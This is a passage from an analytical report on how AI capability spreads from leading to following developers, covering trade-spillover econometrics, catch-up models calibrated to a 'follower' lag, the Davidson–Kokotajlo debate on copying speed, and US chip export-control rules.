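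Weighting by purchases causes a more serious problem. A follower's largest outside expense is probably chips, so the formula would attribute most of what it learns to Nvidia and the owners of data centres. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, a billion output tokens cost $40,000, excluding the charge for input tokens. That is a trivial sum for a company that trains large models, but the text might be very useful for training one. A follower pays nothing to download a rival's weights or read its papers, so both would get zero weight. Trade weights would capture the chip channel reasonably well but almost entirely miss the other three.

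National models also do not count diffusion between developers in the same country. If Moonshot learns from a DeepSeek paper, a national model attributes the gain to China's domestic research stock. It would do the same for the United States if Thinking Machines learned from OpenAI. A model with developers as its units would count both cases, but it would need each company's research spending over many years, and several of these companies are only a few years old.

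Timing is another problem, because Coe and Helpman look for relationships that hold over decades, using one observation a year. A follower six months behind can reach the leader's old position between two observations. The research stocks also change slowly. At a depreciation rate (δ) of 10%, research takes more than six years to lose half its value, and GPT-4 is less than four years old. Assuming faster depreciation and using monthly data would help, but Ruge-Leiva's problem of shared shocks would remain, because all AI developers improve when better chips arrive or someone publishes an important method.

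We therefore can't use any of the estimated elasticities to work out how much a follower gains from OpenAI's research. The model's structure is more useful, because it separates a follower's own research from other people's and requires us to specify how much of that outside research the follower can reach. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity applies more directly, since it was about firms. It implies that a follower short of compute also learns less from its rivals, because it can run fewer of the experiments needed to understand what they did. The spillover model doesn't include any tendency for a follower to grow faster because it is further behind. Modeling that requires an equation that includes the size of the gap.

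### Spillovers in the adoption of AI

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by economists at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, applies trade-based spillovers to the use of AI rather than its development. It first estimates productivity gains from the time or cost that AI saves on individual tasks, each industry's exposure to AI and the share of firms likely to adopt it. It then feeds those gains into a model of 76 trading economies, in which prices, wages and trade adjust, to estimate how much AI will raise incomes over the next decade.

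Trade affects a country's gains from AI in three ways. The country can import cheaper goods and services from places where AI has lowered costs. It can export more if it adopts AI early in industries that AI changes a great deal, or lose sales if it adopts late. Its firms can also learn how to use AI from suppliers in countries that adopted it sooner. In the model, this knowledge spillover raises the lagging country's rate of adoption. Much trade in services goes unrecorded, so the paper also adjusts the weights that determine who learns from whom.

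In the central scenario, AI spreads at about the pace of computers and the internet and adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. Spillovers can add significantly to the gains of countries that are slow to adopt AI.

Filippucci and colleagues take AI capabilities as given and vary them between scenarios. The spillover they model speeds up adoption, not diffusion, so a country could receive the full spillover without any AI developers.

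## Whether trade shares explain who learns from whom

Coe and Helpman's import weights imply that a country learns mainly from the countries it buys from. In 1990, about three-quarters of Canada's imports from the countries in their sample came from the United States, so American research makes up most of Canada's foreign research stock. If trade carries the knowledge, Canada's actual import shares should predict its productivity better than invented shares do. The original regression is no evidence that the knowledge came through trade if invented shares predict productivity just as well.

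### Random trading partners

Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, ran this test on Coe and Helpman's data. He drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each of a country's 21 partners, then divided each number by their total so that the country's shares added up to one. He built the foreign research stocks from these shares, estimated the equations again, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

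| Equation | Foreign research coefficient, true shares | Foreign research coefficient, random shares (average) | Variation explained, true shares | Variation explained, random shares (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.092 | 0.157 | 63% | 70% |
| With a separate G7 effect | 0.060 | 0.126 | 68% | 73% |
| Foreign stock multiplied by imports/output | 0.289 | 0.337 | 71% | 75% |

Random shares did better in every equation, both in the size of the estimated spillover and in how much of the variation in productivity they explained. (The 0.289 differs slightly from Coe and Helpman's 0.294, probably because they revised their data just before publication.)

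One possible explanation is that the random foreign stocks picked up some of the effect of domestic research, whose coefficient in the simplest equation fell from 0.097 to 0.028. Keller therefore removed the part of productivity that domestic research could explain and used foreign research to explain only the rest. This brought the coefficients on foreign research much closer together, at 0.037 with true shares and 0.043 with random ones, but the coefficient with random shares was still larger.

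One of the 1,000 runs shows how little the real pattern of trade mattered. In that run, Japan buys 4% of its imports from the United States instead of the true 46%, and Canada buys more from Portugal than from the United States. The estimated effect of foreign research is 0.037, the same as with the true shares.

Keller (1998, *European Economic Review*) left open the possibility that trade carries knowledge. He pointed out that economists measure research stocks so roughly that the errors could hide any information in the trade shares. Coe and Helpman had also used total trade in goods, which includes much that no factory uses as an input. And in the underlying theory, a country benefits from a new kind of input as soon as it imports any, so the volume of imports may be the wrong thing to measure.

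### Why random shares did so well

Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's shares were essentially simple averages with some random error, so they were not random in the way that mattered.

Suppose a country has four partners, each with a research stock of 100, and over some years the stocks grow by 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With equal weights, the country's foreign stock grows by 50%. Now draw random numbers, as Keller did:

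| Weights on the four partners | Growth of the foreign stock |
|---|---|
| Equal: 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 50% |
| Draws of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, giving 45%, 10%, 25%, 20% | 44% |
| Draws of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, giving 15%, 30%, 20%, 35% | 55% |
| A country like Canada: 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 26% |

Both random rows are near 50%, while the realistic, lopsided weights give about half that. With 21 partners instead of four, the random results are even closer to the average. Each partner's share then averages just under 5% and seldom exceeds 10%, so no run could produce a dependence like Canada's on the United States. Growth rates matter more than levels here because each country's constant absorbs any lasting difference in the size of its foreign stock.

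Coe and Hoffmaister then constructed three other sets of random weights. Coe and colleagues later wrote that these gave extremely small spillovers and explained less of the variation in productivity than the true import shares did. This is what one would expect from pure noise.

The reply answers the charge that any meaningless number would have produced a spillover, but it does not show that import shares matter. On that reading, Keller's experiment compares import weights with equal weights, and equal weights did at least as well. Coe and colleagues accept that in this early work a simple average of partners' research performed about as well as the import-weighted one. An economist would use a simple average if every country could draw on the same world pool of knowledge, whoever it traded with.

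The success of equal weights is not strong evidence for a world pool either. Equal weights give every country almost the same foreign stock, which rises steadily. Productivity also rose over these decades in every country in the sample, so this is the clearest case of Ruge-Leiva's problem of shared shocks.

Even with the true import weights, foreign research stocks grew by similar amounts in most countries. In Coe and colleagues' later data, the import-weighted foreign stocks grew roughly two- to fourfold between 1971 and 2004 in 21 of the 24 countries, while domestic research stocks grew anywhere from about twofold to more than 4,000-fold. Different ways of weighting foreign research mostly produce similar foreign stocks, so a regression can't easily distinguish between them.

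### Putting both explanations in one equation

In 2008, Coe and colleagues included both foreign research stocks, the import-weighted one and the simple average, in the same equation to see which one matters, multiplying each by the ratio of imports to output. On its own, the import-weighted stock had a coefficient of 0.035 and the simple average 0.037. Together, they had coefficients of 0.226 and −0.205. The negative coefficient probably arises because the two stocks move almost in step, so the regression can raise one coefficient and lower the other with hardly any change in its predictions. That is more likely than research abroad lowering productivity at home unless it happens in the right countries. Coe and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is most of the explanation, though they still read the result as favouring import weights.

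Fracasso and Vittucci Marzetti (2015), in *International trade and R&D spillovers*, found a cleaner way to set up the comparison. They used the same 24 countries and years but began with a world pool, then let research in some partner countries count for more:

log F = a + h log H + b log Sᵈ + f log(Sᵂ + ι Sˢ) + e

F is productivity, H is schooling and Sᵈ is domestic research, as before. Sᵂ is the sum of all other countries' research stocks. Sˢ is the same sum for "strong" partners only, those from which the country's imports exceed a threshold. If ι is zero, trade makes no difference and only Sᵂ matters. If ι is 2, each unit of a strong partner's research counts three times, once in Sᵂ and twice in the second term.

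They let a computer search for the threshold that fitted the data best. A search like this can always find some threshold that improves the fit by luck, so they also simulated how much improvement luck alone would produce. They tried several definitions of a strong partner:

| How a partner qualifies as strong | Best threshold | How much a strong partner's research counts (1 + ι) | Fit (log-likelihood; higher is better) |
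|---|---|---|---|
| No strong partners (world pool only) | – | 1.0 | 832 |
| Imports in dollars | 14% above average | 3.4 | 877 |
| Imports relative to both economies' output | 64% below average | 2.0 | 839 |
| Imports adjusted for size and distance | 10% above average | 4.7 | 895 |
| Among the seven largest suppliers | – | 2.4 | 841 |

For all three thresholds in the table, chance alone would produce an improvement over the world pool this large at most about once in a thousand times. This is the best evidence in the dispute that trade patterns are related to who learns from whom. Unlike Coe and Helpman, Fracasso and Vittucci Marzetti did not have to assume that twice as much trade brings twice as much knowledge.

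The adjustment for distance matters because neighbours trade a lot and may also learn from each other for reasons unrelated to trade. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In the estimated model, trade rises with the product of the two outputs to the power 0.36 and falls with distance to the power 0.25, and the adjustment divides out both effects. The fit improved after this adjustment, whereas the result should have weakened if trade had merely been a proxy for distance. The spillovers therefore seem to go with trade that is heavier than the two countries' sizes and distance predict.

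But trade can be unusually heavy because two countries share a legal system or a colonial history, both of which raise trade in the same gravity model. Fracasso and Vittucci Marzetti deliberately did not remove those influences. People and ideas may move more easily between such countries even without trade, and trade may help mostly by bringing people face to face. The result also depends on how many suppliers are counted for each country. With the five largest instead of seven, the extra effect almost disappears, and with nine, the equation fits worse than one that uses a plain world pool.

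### Trade in machinery

Manufacturers can learn little from most imports, so a fairer test would look only at goods likely to carry technology. Keller also tried this in *Trade Patterns, Technology Flows, and Productivity Growth* (1996), matching imports of specialised machines to the industries that use them, such as textile machinery to textile makers and printing presses to printers. The data cover six manufacturing industries in the G7 countries and Sweden from 1970 to 1991.

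This time he shuffled the real import shares among the partners instead of drawing new ones. If an industry bought 60% of its machines from Germany, a given run would assign that 60% to some other country. This kept the shares as uneven as they are in real trade, which his earlier random shares were not. When he shuffled only the foreign shares and left domestic research alone, he still found sizeable spillovers, similar to those with the true shares. When he shuffled the domestic share as well, three-quarters of the estimated effects could no longer be distinguished from zero. So it clearly mattered whether research was done at home or abroad, but it did not seem to matter which foreign country did it.

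Keller then split the effect of foreign research into two sets of terms. The first weighted the seven partners equally, as if an industry spread its purchases evenly among them. The second used the difference between each partner's actual share and a seventh. Adding the second set raised the explained share of the variation in productivity growth from 7.8% to 9.6%. Since this 1.8-point increase is a little under a fifth of 9.6, Keller concluded that trade contributes about 20% of the total effect of foreign research.

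That figure is a share of only the variation that the equation explains, which is less than 10% of the total. In other versions of the equation, trade's contribution was 8%, 26% or not significant. Industries that bought more than a seventh of their machines from a given country tended to have slower productivity growth, except when the country was France or Japan. The only individually significant effect was the negative one for Canada. Trade patterns do help to predict productivity growth here, but most of the effects are the opposite of what one would expect if buying more machines from a country meant learning more from it.

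Keller also had no figures for research on each type of machine, so he divided each country's total machinery research among the industries according to their employment. In his estimates, research on printing presses and on looms therefore always grew at the same rate, and an advance in looms would not stand out in the figures for textile makers.

### Following American research abroad

A different approach is to start with a change in research spending and see where productivity rises afterwards. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, does this with American government research. It uses those changes in five federal agencies' budgets that earlier work had classified as unrelated to economic conditions at the time, and follows productivity in 69 other countries for 15 years after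 each change, with data from 1980 to 2019.

An increase equal to 1% of the federal research stock raises foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. The effect peaks at about 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, but at no more than about 0.7% in OECD countries, where it then fades. Civilian research has a longer-lasting effect than military research. This fits the idea that openness matters, since scientists publish much more of the civilian work and companies can sell the results.

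Among the OECD countries, those with small research stocks gain the most from civilian research, the opposite of what Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. De Souza and colleagues suggest that these countries benefit in ways that need less research at home, such as importing better machines or adopting a new technology without replacing an older one, as with mobile phones in places that never had landlines. The researchers also think openly published science plays a part.

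Imported machines are a trade channel, but the main estimates do not test it, because they assume all 69 countries are equally exposed to American research. De Souza and colleagues infer the channels by looking at which kinds of country gain most. A direct test would compare countries that import a lot of American equipment with similar countries that don't. The effect did not grow over the sample period although world trade did, which is weak evidence against trade as the main channel.

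The precision of the estimates is also doubtful. All 69 countries in the sample face the same American budget changes, so they are not independent trials. As De Souza and colleagues note, their margins of error do not account for other events that affected many countries in the same year.

Patent data suggest the opposite about who benefits. *Knowledge Diffusion, Trade and Innovation across Countries and Sectors* (Cai, Li and Santacreu, 2020) estimates how fast ideas spread among 19 OECD countries from how soon patents in one country cite patents from another. Its model lets ideas travel without goods, and it finds that innovative countries absorb each other's knowledge faster than others do. The two findings can both be true. A country that imports a better machine becomes more productive even if it invents nothing, but that gain doesn't show up in patent citations because only inventors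 file patents.

These studies establish that productivity rises with research done abroad, and that a positive coefficient on an import-weighted stock of foreign research does not show that imports carried the knowledge. There is reasonable evidence that countries do not all learn equally from a common pool. Nobody has shown how much of the learning happens through the goods themselves and how much through the people, investment and publications that tend to follow the same routes. Coe and colleagues list later studies in which weights based on exports, foreign investment or similarity of technology did better than import shares, as one would expect if all of these partly measure the same ties between countries.

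### Designing the test for AI developers

All of these studies are about countries or industries, and none covers AI developers. For developers, a researcher could adapt Fracasso and Vittucci Marzetti's equation:

log E = a + τ + b log Sᵈ + f log(Sᵂ + ι Σ wⱼ Sⱼ) + e

E is how efficiently a follower uses compute. Sᵈ is its own research stock and Sᵂ is everyone else's combined. The weight wⱼ is developer j's share of the follower's outside dealings through one channel, and τ is a constant for each month that absorbs whatever affects all developers at once. If ι is above zero, followers learn more from the developers they deal with most. Each channel needs its own weights, and so its own data:

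| Channel | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Capacity each supplier ships or rents to each follower | Rented chips may never enter the follower's country |
| Model outputs | Tokens each developer sells to each follower | Sellers hold the records, and a reseller can hide the real customer |
| Published weights | Each follower's downloads of each developer's models | One download can serve a whole company |
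| Papers | Citations in each follower's technical reports | People can copy a method without citing it |
| People | Researchers who move from each developer to each follower | Moves are few, and one person may matter more than fifty others |

Cai and colleagues' method would suit the papers best, because it estimates the speed of diffusion while allowing for differences in how often people cite work and how quickly that work goes out of date. Cai and colleagues warn that citations miss reverse engineering and whatever companies keep secret. AI companies keep a great deal secret.

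Even with perfect data, the test might fail because so few developers are worth learning from. Suppose one follower gets 80% of its model outputs from OpenAI and 20% from Anthropic, and another does the reverse. The two leaders' research stocks start out equal, then OpenAI's doubles in a year while Anthropic's grows 2.2-fold. The first follower's weighted stock grows 2.04-fold and the second's 2.16-fold. If the elasticity is 0.1, close to Coe and Helpman's simplest estimate for countries, the second follower gains about 0.6% more efficiency than the first. No current measure of a developer's efficiency is nearly precise enough to detect that difference. Shuffling the shares, as Keller did, would hardly change the results, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that access to outputs doesn't matter.

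Trade shares explain even less for chips. If nearly every follower relies on Nvidia, their shares are almost identical and cannot explain why one follower does better than another. Differences in how many chips each follower gets might explain it, but that would show the benefit of more compute, not of learning from a particular supplier.

Without the monthly constant τ, the equation has the same problem with shared shocks as the national equations. But adding τ prevents the equation from measuring the world pool's effect, because Sᵂ is nearly the same for every follower and τ absorbs it. The same happens with any channel that is open to everyone. If every follower can read DeepSeek's papers and download Moonshot's weights on the day they appear, a regression has no differences in access to use. The channels that spread capability most evenly would therefore be the hardest to detect, and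 a small estimated effect would not mean that they were unimportant.

A sudden change in a follower's access would be more informative than years of stable trade shares. Suppose a leader stopped selling outputs to some followers but not to others. If the followers it cut off had been improving their efficiency by 10% a quarter and slowed to 7%, while the rest stayed at 10%, the three-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of how much the access had contributed. The comparison would work only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at similar rates. It would be unreliable if the leader cut off the followers that were copying it most successfully, or if followers expected the change and collected the outputs they needed in advance.

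## A model of a follower that both researches and copies

A follower that is far behind has more left to copy than one that has nearly caught up. Coe and Helpman's equation leaves this out, but another family of economic models is based on the gap between leader and follower.

### Closing a share of the gap

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) set out to explain why education helps economies grow. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods sooner, presumably because they could read about a new seed or machine and judge whether it would pay. Less educated farmers were prudent to wait and see how the new method worked for others.

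The model compares the technology that people use, A, with the best that they could be using, T. Each year people close a share Φ of the gap, and Φ rises with education:

yearly increase in A = Φ × (T − A)

If T grows at a steady rate λ, A eventually grows at the same rate, and the gap settles at a constant proportion:

(T − A) / A = λ / Φ

Suppose T grows by 10% a year and people close 20% of the gap each year. T then stays 50% above A, which is about four years of progress. If more education doubles Φ to 40%, the gap falls to 25%, or a little over two years. A grows by 10% a year in both cases. A follower can therefore keep pace with the frontier even if it is bad at copying, but it stays further behind than one that is good at it.

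Nelson and Phelps first tried a simpler version, in which people adopt every technique after a fixed delay. They found it unsatisfactory, partly because people should adopt a very profitable technique sooner than a marginal one. The two versions also differ in what happens if the frontier stops advancing. With a fixed delay of six months, everyone catches up in six months. If people close the same share of the remaining gap each month, their progress slows as the gap shrinks and they never fully catch up.

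### Adding the follower's own research

In Nelson and Phelps's model T simply arrives from outside, and the people adopting it do no research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds the follower's research in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In its simplest form, the equation is:

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

Here a is what the follower's own research adds each month, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Chips mainly affect a, because they determine how much research the follower can do. Model outputs, leaked methods and the leader's papers affect δ.

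If the leader advances by v units a month, the gap changes by v − a − δG. When the gap is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away. When it is large, copying is fast and the follower gains ground. The gap stops changing when the two balance:

G = (v − a) / δ

Dividing this by v gives the lag in months. Suppose that each month the leader advances 1 unit, the follower's own research adds 0.2 units, and copying closes 10% of the gap. The lag settles at (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8 months. Copying then adds 0.8 units a month, so the follower advances as fast as the leader even though its own research is only a fifth as fast.

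If the leader then stops, the follower needs this many months to draw level:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

In the example that is ln(5) / 0.1, or about 16 months, twice the lag. The follower closes the first half of the gap in five months and needs another 11 for the second half, because there is less and less to copy. Changing the two inputs separately shows what each one does:

| Follower | Steady lag | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
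|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 months | 16 months |
| Copying rate halved to 5% | 16 months | 32 months |
| Own research halved to 0.1 | 9 months | 23 months |

Halving the follower's own research hardly changes the lag, because a slightly wider gap gives the follower more to copy, which makes up for the lost research. The cut matters much more once the leader stops, since the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

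The lag also takes a long time to reach its steady value. If the copying rate halved, the lag would grow from eight months to only about nine in the first three months, and it would take 14 months to reach 12, halfway to the new steady value of 16. Someone who measured the lag shortly after a leader cut off access to its models could easily conclude that the cutoff had very little effect.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, but its lead shrinks. At half its old speed, the leader in the example would end up 3 units ahead instead of 8. If it then stopped, the follower could catch up in nine months. At less than 0.2 units a month, the leader would eventually fall behind.

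The equation treats research and copying as separate, which conflicts with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that absorptive capacity comes from doing research. If halving the follower's research also reduced its copying rate from 10% to 8%, the lag would settle at 0.9 / 0.08, or about 11 months, rather than nine. Nelson and Phelps allow for something like this by letting Φ depend on education, but in Gan's equation δ is a fixed number. The model also has only one leader and one follower, so it leaves out anything Moonshot might learn from DeepSeek.

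### Where the 81% comes from

Gan applies the equation to a future in which AI does more and more of the research. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The follower's own research now accelerates:

follower's monthly progress = a × e^(γt) × φ(F) / φ(0) + δ × G

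The factor e^(γt) represents the growth of research capacity. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so capacity doubles every year. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Copying stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

*Agreements Have a Clock* then sets a and δ so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. With these values, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research would run at 13% of the leader's speed, which is the speed this model gives for a developer with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

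Both targets come from another group's judgments. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, puts the American lead over China at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The first figure is in line with the measured lags, most of which were six to seven months this autumn. No one can check the second, because no leader has ever stopped.

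The 81% is therefore implied by the model rather than measured, and it depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two targets, the catch-up time and the lag. With constant research speed and a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of four months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from copying, six months implies 80% and eight months implies 58%. If the lag is instead fixed at six months, a catch-up time of nine months would imply 58%, and 18 months would imply 94%. When Gan doubles the time the leader takes to get from 0 to 1 and refits the model to the same two targets, the share only rises from 81% to 82%.

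This reasoning is also partly circular. The AI Futures Project expects catching up to take longer than the lead would suggest because it believes that much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. The large share for copying that the model derives from that year therefore partly reflects the forecasters' existing belief about copying.

The result also depends on the assumption that followers close a fixed share of the gap. In Gan's equation, a catch-up time equal to the lag means that the follower copies nothing, but in the fixed-delay version that Nelson and Phelps rejected, it would mean that the follower copies everything. A developer that reproduces each of the leader's releases six months later, from the last published paper or the last batch of outputs, would therefore look like an independent researcher in this calibration.

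A measured lag cannot settle the matter either. Gan works out several followers that all start six months behind and advance at the same initial speed, but depend on copying to different degrees. The last column shows their catch-up times if both sides first pause for a year while continuing to add chips, and the follower then secretly resumes:

| Share of initial progress from copying | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a 12-month pause |
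|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months |

On the day the pause begins, all four followers would score the same on every benchmark, but they differ in what they could do without a leader to follow. The catch-up times fall during the pause because the followers gain compute for research, even though the capability gap doesn't change.

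### Whether copying keeps pace with faster research

In Gan's calibration, the copying rate stays at 10.6% a month however fast the leader moves. That is a strong assumption in a scenario where the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in about three months. In that time, copying alone would close little more than a quarter of a fixed gap. Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo have argued about whether this assumption is right.

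In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others combined once AI can do almost any human job. He thinks copying is the best reason to doubt it. Countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century by adopting existing technology, and he expects the same forces to operate again unless the leading country makes a large, coordinated effort to stop them.

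His argument is that American companies would compete to sell advanced AI abroad. The AI would supply a vast amount of thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. If the American government banned such sales, the customers might turn to Chinese companies instead. Davidson can imagine a government trying to stop the sales anyway if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind. He says he is least sure of this part of the essay.

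Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, replied that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer and copy a new product, and by then it would be obsolete.

Davidson answered that goods would also move faster in such an economy, and customers would adopt them faster. He saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies faces the same design problem with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would follow if both sides had equally good AI, but he was interested in the case where they did not. He thought the AI of a project six months behind might still be worse than the best human researchers when the leader's research was already running at 100 times its normal speed.

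The simple model shows what is at stake. In the earlier example, let the leader become ten times as fast, and wait for the gap to settle:

| What becomes ten times as fast | Steady gap | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 units | 8 months |
| The leader, the follower's research and copying | 8 units | 0.8 months |
| The leader and the follower's research | 80 units | 8 months |
| The leader only | 98 units | 9.8 months |

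If Davidson is right that copying speeds up as much as invention, the second row applies and the gap does not grow. By Kokotajlo's argument, the follower is nearer the last row. The lag there is still under ten months, and it cannot exceed ten while the copying rate stays at 10% a month, but the follower is 12 times as far behind in capability.

On the way there, the lag would shrink for a while even as the gap grew, which can happen whenever the frontier speeds up. In the last row, the lag first falls from eight months to about three and a half, because the follower soon reaches the level the leader had reached when it sped up. It then rises towards 9.8 months.

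Davidson accepted that in the fast scenario, a six-month lead could be roughly equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that German firms using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up. But he expected improvements in AI software to run out eventually. Followers would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and if building robots and factories took many more years, they would still have time to copy them. Competing American companies might also sell German firms the AI they needed to do this. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to come so quickly that the leader would control more than half of the economy that mattered before anyone caught up.

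Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether followers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's, which depends partly on what leaders choose to sell. The two agree that espionage would become less important as AI replaced the human staff who leak secrets, though Davidson doubts that espionage accounts for much of today's diffusion.

### When an early lead compounds

In the simple model, the leader's speed doesn't depend on how far ahead it is. If a lead makes the leader faster, copying may not be enough to contain the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, studies this with two competing economic blocs. The report assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably.

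The model follows several gaps at once, including one in the quality of AI, X, and one in how widely each bloc uses it, Z. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wide use produces data and experience that help to improve it. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and if both blocs have enough chips, the two gaps change each year as follows:

change in X = −p × X + β × Z

change in Z = ρ × X − q × Z

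Here p and q are the rates at which diffusion and other forms of catching up close each gap, while β and ρ measure how much each gap widens the other. If p and q are positive, both gaps shrink in the long run when p × q is greater than β × ρ, and grow when p × q is smaller.

Sytsma uses an illustrative value of 0.14 for p, which would halve the quality gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. Suppose q is also 0.14 and the two gaps start out equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by about 4% a year. If both are 0.2, the gaps grow by about 6% a year and double roughly every 12 years. Diffusion is just as strong in the second case, and either gap would close if the other did not exist.

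A lead can also compound without that exchange between quality and use. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, p itself can become negative, and the quality gap then widens itself. Chips add another loop, because a bloc's hardware limits how much AI it can use, and a richer bloc can buy more hardware, use more AI and become richer still. Sytsma concludes that an early lead could become permanent even if AI never improves itself, and that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small. His simulations cover a wide range of assumptions and produce both leads that fade and leads that grow, so they do not show which to expect.

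How likely this is depends heavily on the speed of copying. Gan's 10.6% a month would halve a gap in six or seven months, about nine times as fast as in Sytsma's illustration. At that rate, β and ρ would both have to exceed about 1.3 a year, rather than 0.14, for the lead to compound. Gan's rate is for AI capability alone, while Sytsma's is for the technology of whole economies, and neither author measured the rate they used.

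Both models also keep the closing rate constant however wide the gap is. Sytsma notes that if followers copied a larger share of the gap as it widened, a lead that grows without limit in his model would instead level off, though possibly at a very large size.

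## Chips bought, rented and smuggled

Chips give a follower the capacity to train models, run experiments and serve users, but not the leader's methods. Suppose a training run would take 3 million hours on a single Nvidia H100. A follower with 750 of these chips would need 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. With 7,500 it would need 17 days, provided the chips worked together as efficiently, and it could spend the remaining five months trying other designs. But more chips wouldn't help it recognise a bad design, so it could also waste compute ten times as fast.

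Training depends mostly on how many calculations a chip can do each second. Serving users depends more on memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly while generating an answer. A chip that is mediocre for training can therefore be good for serving. Nvidia's chips also come with CUDA, the company's software for programming them. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025), Chinese companies prefer CUDA to any Chinese alternative. A follower that buys Nvidia hardware can therefore also use software that others spent years developing.

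Unlike its American rivals, a Chinese follower has to buy such chips under an American licence, rent them in another country, get them through smugglers, or make do with Chinese ones.

### What the rules measure

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls on chips. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. TPP is based on a chip's peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, and does not account for memory.

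The bureau has changed its test several times since 2022:

| Rule | What it tests | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing speed together with the speed of connections to other chips | The H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP per square millimetre of chip | The H20, with much less processing power |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second | The H200, with a licence |
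| November 2026 | Total TPP that a data centre abroad provides to Chinese companies | Up to about 750 H100s per data centre without a licence |

Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the bureau's aims for the first rule, which were to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rule covered only chips that were fast at both processing and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could offer China the H800, which matched the H100 in processing for AI but had slower connections. Developers split large models across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slower connections delay training but don't prevent it. Good engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips spend less time waiting.

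A year later the bureau stopped relying on connection speed. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, it adopted performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area. A limit on TPP alone would have let suppliers sell several small chips in place of one large one, so the density test catches small chips with high processing power for their size. The bureau also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through intermediaries in other countries.

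Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. An H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast, depending on the number format, and the higher ratio implies a TPP of about 2,400 for the H20. But the H20 had good memory, which made it useful for serving models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs a US House panel on China, wrote in July 2025 that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. His letter also cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, so the chip was evidently used for training as well as serving.

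Moolenaar wrote because the government had just lifted a ban on the H20. He argued that officials should have compared it with the best chip China could make in quantity, rather than with the best American chips. He wanted a performance limit set just above that Chinese chip and raised as Chinese production improved.

In December 2025, President Trump instead went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so the best chip Chinese companies could lawfully buy would become almost seven times as powerful on this measure.

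### Chips sold under licence

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security refused nearly all applications to sell advanced AI chips to China, under a policy called a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The change covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

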